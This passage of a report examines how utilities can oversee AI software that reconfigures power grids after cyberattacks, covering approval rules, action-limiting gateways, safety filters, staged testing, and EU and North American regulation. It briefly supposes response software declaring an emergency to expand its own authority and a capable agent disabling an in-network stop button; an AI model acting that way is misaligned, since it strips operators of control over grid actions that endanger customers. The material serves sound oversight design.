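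The veto is therefore better only if real attacks happen more than about once every two years. The share of unanswered requests doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. Most substations are attacked much less often, so the machine should not act if nobody answers its request.

The same utility can change the rule when the risk changes. During a confirmed attack elsewhere on its grid, it could switch for a few hours from requiring a person's approval to letting the software act unless a person vetoes the action. A person should make that change, because software that could declare an emergency by itself could expand its own authority.

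### Limiting what the software can do

Whichever form of approval a utility chooses, it can also put a separate program, called a gateway, between the response software and the substations. The gateway forwards only commands that are within certain limits, which the response software cannot change.

The simplest limit is a list of permitted actions. The list might let the software operate 12 named feeder switches and block messages to 20 named RTUs. The gateway would reject any other command. An attacker who takes over the software could then operate only those 12 switches, rather than every breaker that the control room can reach. The list should leave out devices with unusual dependencies, such as a relay that trips its line when it loses communication.

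Permitted actions can still do harm if the software takes too many of them, so the gateway also needs to limit their number and combined size. A limit of 10 MW per action and three actions an hour would still let the software disconnect 180 MW in six hours, so the total disconnected at any one time also needs a cap. In the earlier example in which three false triggers used up 80 MW of reserve, a limit of two generator trips in six hours would have prevented the third trip.

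An attacker can exploit a cap by provoking false alarms until the software has used up its allowance, then starting the real attack. When the software gets close to a cap, the gateway should alert an operator, who can investigate and decide whether to raise the cap.

Next, the gateway calculates what the action would do. In the earlier example of three lines carrying 80 MW each, opening one line passes a power-flow check because the other two can carry the extra load. The N-1 check then simulates losing one of those two, which would overload the last line, so the gateway rejects even the first opening.

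During an attack, the grid may fail the N-1 check before the software does anything. A gateway can then reject any action that makes the worst outcome worse, rather than requiring the grid to pass. Requiring a pass would block every proposal, including one that would reduce the danger.

Control rooms already have much of what this check requires. PNNL's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* explains that transmission operators must run tools such as real-time contingency analysis, which calculates the effect of losing each component. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, compared programs that choose grid layouts and found that all the suppliers could offer a fast DC calculation followed by a fuller AC check, but that the programs were not integrated with the grid companies' SCADA and energy management systems. Neither the DC nor the AC calculation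 shows whether generators will stay synchronized, so an action that could affect stability needs a separate simulation.

All these calculations can be wrong if their inputs are falsified. A gateway that used the false load reading for feeder B, described in the section on rerouting, would approve the transfer that overloads the feeder. A separate meter with its own communication link would show the true load. The gateway can require the two readings to agree within, say, 10% before it lets the software act.

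### Stopping the software safely

The machine's authority should expire unless someone renews it. A block on an RTU, for instance, could end after 30 minutes if no operator extends it, so that a forgotten false alarm doesn't leave the control room without access to the RTU all weekend. The gateway should warn the operator before the block expires, because a patient attacker could wait for it to end.

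Automatically reversing a breaker operation after a set time would be dangerous. If an open breaker closed again after 30 minutes, it could energise a line on which a crew was working. The software's permission to operate the breaker should expire instead, and the breaker should stay as it is until a person decides what to do.

The grid also has to keep working without the AI system. Relays, under-frequency load shedding and local voltage control should not depend on it, and operators need written procedures for the rest. Those procedures have to cover the possibility that the software fails halfway through a job. If it has opened the switch between sections 3 and 4 but not closed the tie to feeder B, they have to specify whether the operator should complete the transfer or undo it.

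Finally, staff need a disconnect mechanism that the software can't alter. This could be a key switch in the control room that physically interrupts the link between the gateway and the substations. A stop button in a program on the same network is weaker, since an attacker or a capable agent might disable it. The switch should cut only the AI system's commands and leave the relays and the operators' own commands working, because otherwise staff would hesitate to use it.

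### What does a safety filter cost?

A gateway that only rejects commands may leave the grid with no response. A safety filter also replaces an unsafe command with another action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested such a filter on simulated grids. The filter simulated one step ahead and rejected any action predicted to push a line past its thermal limit. The paper's main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but according to the appendix, the filter did nothing after rejecting an action.

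Malik also tested a two-layer controller, in which a learned system proposes a goal for the grid's layout and a separate layer carries it out. Its only actions were opening a single line or doing nothing, and each run lasted at most 200 steps.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, normal conditions | Learned agent | 164 | 92% | Not applicable |
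| | Agent with filter | 188 | 89% | Not reported |
| 14-bus grid, forced line outage | Learned agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Agent with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two layers with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Learned agent | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Filter without two layers | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two layers without filter | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two layers with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

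After a line outage, the filter more than tripled the agent's survival time, but the busiest line still reached 114% of its limit on average. One likely reason is that replacing every harmful action with no action does nothing to relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. A better filter would need a list of remedies, such as moving generation or shedding a small amount of load.

The filter's drawbacks appeared on the larger grid, where the plain agent survived every run and filtering therefore could not improve survival. The version with only a filter had about 19 actions vetoed per run and a slightly higher peak loading, 91% instead of 88%. That comparison is uncertain because the paper describes this version in one place as the learned agent with a filter and in another as random actions with a filter. On the small grid in normal conditions, the filter improved both the agent's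 reward and its survival, with no visible drawback.

These results need independent confirmation. The paper is a preprint by a single author, most of its small-grid results come from 20 or 30 runs, and it still contains a note about replacing the figures. The filter also doesn't apply the N-1 criterion, so an agent could open several lines one at a time, pass the check at each step and leave the grid unable to survive the next failure.

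Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller gives the broader idea some support. Its optimisation program did badly alone but became useful once a simulation checked its proposals. In both cases, the check and the method of choosing actions improved the result together, so a utility can't assume that a good filter will make a poor controller safe.

### An illustration: four actions, four kinds of authority

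The following assignment is an illustration, not an industry standard. It assumes a utility with all the limits described above, and the times and effects would differ on another grid.

| Action after a cyber alarm | Time available | How easily can staff undo it? | Customers affected by a mistake | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block commands to one RTU | Seconds | Within seconds | Usually none at first | Software acts, operator can cancel |
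| Close a tie switch | Minutes | Within minutes, if the switch still responds | Thousands | Operator approves each action |
| Open a transmission line | Usually minutes | Minutes, after checks at both ends | None, or very many if other lines overload | Operator approves each action after an N-1 check |
| Split the grid | Seconds | Possibly hours | Hundreds of thousands | People approve the plan and arm it in advance |

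Blocking commands to an RTU is a good candidate for action without human approval because an attacker may send the next command within a second. The block should stop commands but let readings through, so that the operator can still monitor the substation. It should lapse after 30 minutes unless the operator renews it. If alarms appear at several RTUs together, a cap should limit the software to, say, three blocks, because a faulty update could also have caused the alarms and the control room must not lose control of a whole district.

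Whether a person must approve closing a tie switch depends on why the customers lost power. In the feeder example, sections 3 and 4 need 4 MW, so a five-minute wait for approval leaves about 0.33 MWh undelivered. If the transfer trips feeder B, its original customers, who draw 7 MW, lose 7 MWh if the outage lasts an hour. Approval is therefore worthwhile if it prevents such a trip in more than about one transfer in 21. Software that handles ordinary faults reliably can probably close the switch without approval. After a cyber alarm, when someone may have falsified the load readings, the utility should require approval, and the operator should check the load with a separate meter.

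A suspected intruder is rarely a reason to open a transmission line within seconds. If the line has a short circuit, its relay opens it without human approval. Otherwise, opening the line removes capacity that the grid may need to withstand the attacker's next move. The operator usually has time to consider milder actions, such as blocking commands to the breaker and redispatching generation to reduce the flow on the line.

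Splitting the grid into islands affects more customers than the other responses, but there may be less time to approve it. Before an attack, engineers can therefore study a few possible boundaries and the load to disconnect in each island, and managers can approve the resulting plans. When the threat rises, an operator arms one of them. The software may carry out that plan only if local relays also detect that generators are falling out of step, so a false cyber alarm alone can't split the grid. If the danger develops slowly enough, the operator sees a countdown and can cancel the split.

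Under this arrangement, the learned system should not draw a new boundary during the event, even if it might be better. Nobody would have time to examine the new boundary first, and a mistake would be very hard to undo.

### Introducing the software in stages

A utility can begin by replaying recorded data from its own grid through the software, including data from storms, faults and maintenance. The replay shows when the software would have raised an alarm and what it would have done, but not whether the action would have worked, because the recorded data doesn't include the action's effects on the grid.

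Hardware-in-the-loop testing fills that gap, because the simulated grid responds to the software's commands. Engineers can delay messages, falsify readings, make a breaker stick, or cut off the AI system halfway through a sequence. They should also test attacks this way, since a working grid will probably not experience enough of them. The people designing the attacks should be able to adapt them to the defence, unlike the opponents in the grid competitions.

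In silent running, the software receives live readings and chooses actions, but its commands go only to a log. Operators work as usual without seeing its choices, so the software can't influence theirs. Engineers then review cases where the two disagreed. Some disagreements will come from mistakes by the software or the operators, and others will reveal local knowledge that nobody had written down.

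Silent running can measure the false alarm rate well if it lasts long enough. After about 3,000 independent checks with no errors, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Hourly checks at 100 substations would reach that number in just over a day. But at that pace, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 876 false alarms a year. Reducing them to about nine a year requires an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and confirming that rate with the same confidence takes roughly 300,000 checks without an error, or 125 days. Checks made an hour apart aren't fully independent, so the trial should probably cover a whole year of weather and maintenance.

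After that, the utility can give the software limited live authority, starting with one easily reversible action, such as blocking commands to an RTU, at a few substations. The utility should decide beforehand what results would justify extending or ending that authority, because a team that has spent two years on a system may excuse its first mistakes. Swissgrid's tool went from prototype to advice to autopilot, but a balancing tool can learn from imbalances every day, while a cyber response tool may go years without a real attack.

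Retraining the AI system or changing its software can introduce errors that earlier tests would not have found. The new version should therefore be tested again on replayed data, then run without issuing commands while the approved version or an operator keeps control. A change to the grid, such as a new line or a large solar farm, may require the same tests even if the software is unchanged.

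## What do laws and standards require?

Few binding rules deal directly with software that reconfigures a power grid after a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act will probably classify a machine-learning system that opens breakers as high-risk, but the resulting duties don't start until 2 December 2027. North America already has mandatory standards for remedial action schemes, but they suit schemes with rules that engineers set in advance. The most relevant guidance, which nine security agencies published in December 2025, is voluntary.

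### When does the AI Act treat grid software as high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses of AI, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply.

The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It therefore excludes protective relays with fixed limits and remedial action schemes that follow hand-written rules. It is less clear whether the Act covers optimisation programs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists AI technologies for the purpose of appointing outside assessors, and one entry covers AI based on "search and optimisation". A grid controller might therefore fall under the Act even if it doesn't use machine learning.

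The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, the user must also be a "critical entity", an organisation its government has designated as essential under a separate directive. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the same software is outside this high-risk category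 if a company without that designation uses it. A utility doesn't have to tell its supplier that it has been designated, but it can demand compliance in the purchase contract.

### Does the cybersecurity exclusion cover a system that opens breakers?

Under Recital 55 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A supplier could argue that its response software serves only to contain intruders and is therefore exempt. The Omnibus gives this argument some support because it lets the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) determine the intended purpose.

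The argument is weak for software that opens breakers, because it does so to prevent physical consequences, such as overloads or damaged equipment, and not solely for cybersecurity. A failure of the software could also endanger people who depend on the supply, which is enough under the second half of the new definition. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, classifies a system that monitors a grid's communication network as not high-risk. That system only alerts security staff and runs independently of the equipment that controls the grid. Response software that opens breakers does more than alert staff, and it does not run independently of that equipment. In the page's road traffic examples, AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that only analyses traffic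 flow is not.

The examples are less helpful for software that advises an operator, because the same software could fit both an example that is high-risk and one that is not. The high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. The other detects anomalies for an operator to check, and is not high-risk because it merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process".

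The table applies these rules to learned systems at a utility that is a critical entity. It is an interpretation, not a ruling.

| What the AI does after a cyber alarm | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts security staff | Not high-risk | Matches a draft example |
| Blocks traffic from an office computer | Not high-risk | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
| Blocks messages to a relay or RTU | Uncertain | A mistake could disable protection or trip a line |
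| Recommends a switching plan | Uncertain | The draft examples conflict |
| Opens breakers or sheds load | Probably high-risk | It acts on the supply, and a mistake could endanger people |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft appeared seven weeks before Parliament and the Council adopted the new definition of a safety component. McCann FitzGerald reads the draft as requiring a safety component to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The new definition is broader because it also covers components whose failure is dangerous.

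### What will the Act require, and from when?

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. If staff can undo an action quickly, such as blocking commands to a remote terminal unit, a utility could probably comply by having someone monitor the system and step in when needed. Automatically splitting the grid is harder to reconcile with the article, because restoring the grid may take hours. A stop button isn't enough if pressing it leaves a switching sequence half finished, because the grid may then be unsafe.

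Grid suppliers will mostly assess their own compliance. Under Annex III, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as face recognition. A utility that wants an independent check will have to ask for one in its contract.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed even if technical standards aren't ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

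Older systems get a generous exemption. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to avoid changing an old model, even though a learned controller needs updating as the grid changes. It isn't clear whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

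Two other EU laws affect the response to an attack. The NIS2 directive requires important companies, including many electricity companies, to prepare for cyber incidents. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The EU's network code on cybersecurity adds rules for companies that matter to cross-border electricity flows, including on sharing information about attacks. Neither law specifies which breakers a utility should open or whether software may open them, but the utility could have to report an automatic disconnection as part of an incident.

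### How do North American standards treat automatic schemes?

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They cover the high-voltage grid but generally not local distribution, so they don't apply to most automatic feeder switching.

The standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, took effect in 2021. A utility must submit each new or functionally modified scheme to its reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator normally has four months to review it, and the utility must resolve any reliability problems before putting the scheme into service. The standard relaxes some tests for schemes whose failure could do only limited harm.

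| Requirement in PRC-012-2 | Difficulty for a learned controller |
|---|---|
| A mistaken operation caused by one faulty component must leave the grid stable and within its limits | The mistake could be any action the controller is able to take |
| The failure of one component must not stop the grid from meeting its performance requirements | A backup copy of the same neural network may make the same error |
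| Planners must re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years | The controller may become outdated sooner |
| The utility must analyse each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days | Engineers may be unable to establish why the controller chose its action |

Because of the first requirement, limits on the software matter for its approval. Suppose a controller can open any of 12 breakers. Reviewers would have to consider 4,095 combinations, each at several levels of demand. If the gateway described in the previous section lets the controller open no more than three, the number falls to 298. Checking those is still a lot of work, but a computer could do it.

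It is unclear whether a learned response system would count as a remedial action scheme. NERC defines these as schemes that detect "predetermined System conditions" and act automatically. A line outage is clearly such a condition, but a suspected intrusion may not be. The definition also excludes automatic sequences that only a system operator can start. Software that carries out a plan after an operator approves it might therefore avoid the design review, even if the operator had only seconds to look at the plan.

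Other standards give people authority over the grid. Transmission operators must staff their control rooms with certified operators, and the standard TOP-001 requires them to act, or instruct others to act, to keep the grid reliable. A power station must normally obey such an instruction unless obeying would be unsafe or illegal. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so a power station may not have the same duty to obey a program. These rules still allow a utility to let software switch its own breakers, as remedial action schemes already do.

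The standard CIP-008-6 requires utilities to have a cyber incident response plan for their more important systems and to test it at least every 15 months. They must report a successful attack within an hour of determining that it is reportable. The standard lets each utility decide what action to take on the grid.

None of these standards contains a test designed for control systems that use machine learning. NERC gave the U.S. Department of Energy its views on AI in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, then published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. White papers don't bind utilities, and this one is not known to have led to a mandatory standard. An August 2025 white paper from ERCOT presents machine learning in real-time operations as a source of recommendations for operators.

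### What do the security agencies advise?

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is guidance from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, so the guidance covers power grids as well as factories and waterworks.

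The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend triggers for human intervention, such as a safety limit, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the equipment's state. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, which would rule out letting a language model decide by itself to isolate a substation.

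The guidance recommends setting thresholds at which a utility switches from AI back to conventional automation or manual control, but gives no figures. Choosing a threshold is difficult. Suppose a response system is expected to raise nine false alarms a year at random times. If the utility switches the AI off whenever there are two in a month, it will do so in about two months of every year, even though the system is performing as expected. With a limit of three, this happens in about one month every two years, but the utility may take longer to notice a real deterioration.

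The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent route back in. This works well for forecasting or maintenance advice, but it conflicts with automatic response, because software that opens breakers needs a route back to the equipment. An attacker might use the same route, though the gateway's list of permitted actions would limit that danger.

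The guidance is less helpful on the details of grid response because both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where a mistake might lead someone to replace a part too early. It also states that it imposes no requirements and that any action under it is voluntary. A utility could still make the advice binding on its supplier through a contract. For instance, the contract could require that the utility be able to disable AI features and that the supplier notify it promptly after finding that the AI can act improperly.

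### Who answers for a wrongful disconnection?

Suppose an attacker falsifies a substation's readings, a supplier's software opens the breakers in response, and a patient at a nearby clinic is injured when the power fails. The attacker is to blame but may never be found. The patient could try to claim compensation from the utility, which allowed the software to operate the breakers, or from the supplier, which built it.

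CISA and its partner agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and they advise companies to define everyone's role in advance to avoid confusion over liability. A contract can divide the cost of liability between a utility and its supplier, but it generally can't take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because an attacker exploited the defect. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production. The hardest question would be whether the software was defective, since even a good detector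 raises some false alarms.

In the United States, whether a utility is liable for an interruption depends on state law and on the utility's terms of service, which often limit claims. Two cases from the 1977 New York blackout had different outcomes. The state's highest court upheld a verdict of gross negligence against the utility Con Edison in favour of a grocery chain. It later rejected a claim from a tenant who had fallen on an unlit staircase, because his landlord held the contract for electricity there. Neither case involved AI. Although the agencies' guidance is voluntary, a court could reasonably treat it as evidence of careful practice, so a utility that ignored it might find its decision harder to defend.

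Good records will matter in any such dispute. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Companies should store the logs away from the equipment, as the factory resets in Poland showed.

### How can anyone approve a system that keeps learning?

Approval normally applies to a particular version of a system. A controller that keeps learning after its tests soon differs from the version engineers approved.

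The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, a provider could state that retraining may adjust alarm thresholds within a certain range but may not add new switching actions. This works only if the provider can predict how retraining will change the controller's behaviour, which is difficult with a neural network.

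PRC-012-2 is less flexible, because changing a scheme's logic other than to correct an error counts as a functional modification and requires another review. If a utility retrained a controller monthly and each review took the full four months, about four versions would be waiting for approval at any time.

Testing takes time too. In the previous section's example, confirming a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 took 125 days of error-free checks at 100 substations. A utility that wanted the same evidence for each new version could introduce at most two or three versions a year. More frequent updates would have to rely on recorded data and simulation, which provide weaker evidence about the live grid.

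By 2 August 2027, every EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. Such a test could show how a controller behaves after retraining.

For now, the simplest approach is to stop the controller from learning while in service, and to put each retrained version through the staged tests in the previous section before submitting it for approval. Engineers can also ask reviewers to approve the gateway's limits separately, since these don't change when the controller does. The limits would cap the harm a new version could do, but they wouldn't show that it makes good decisions.
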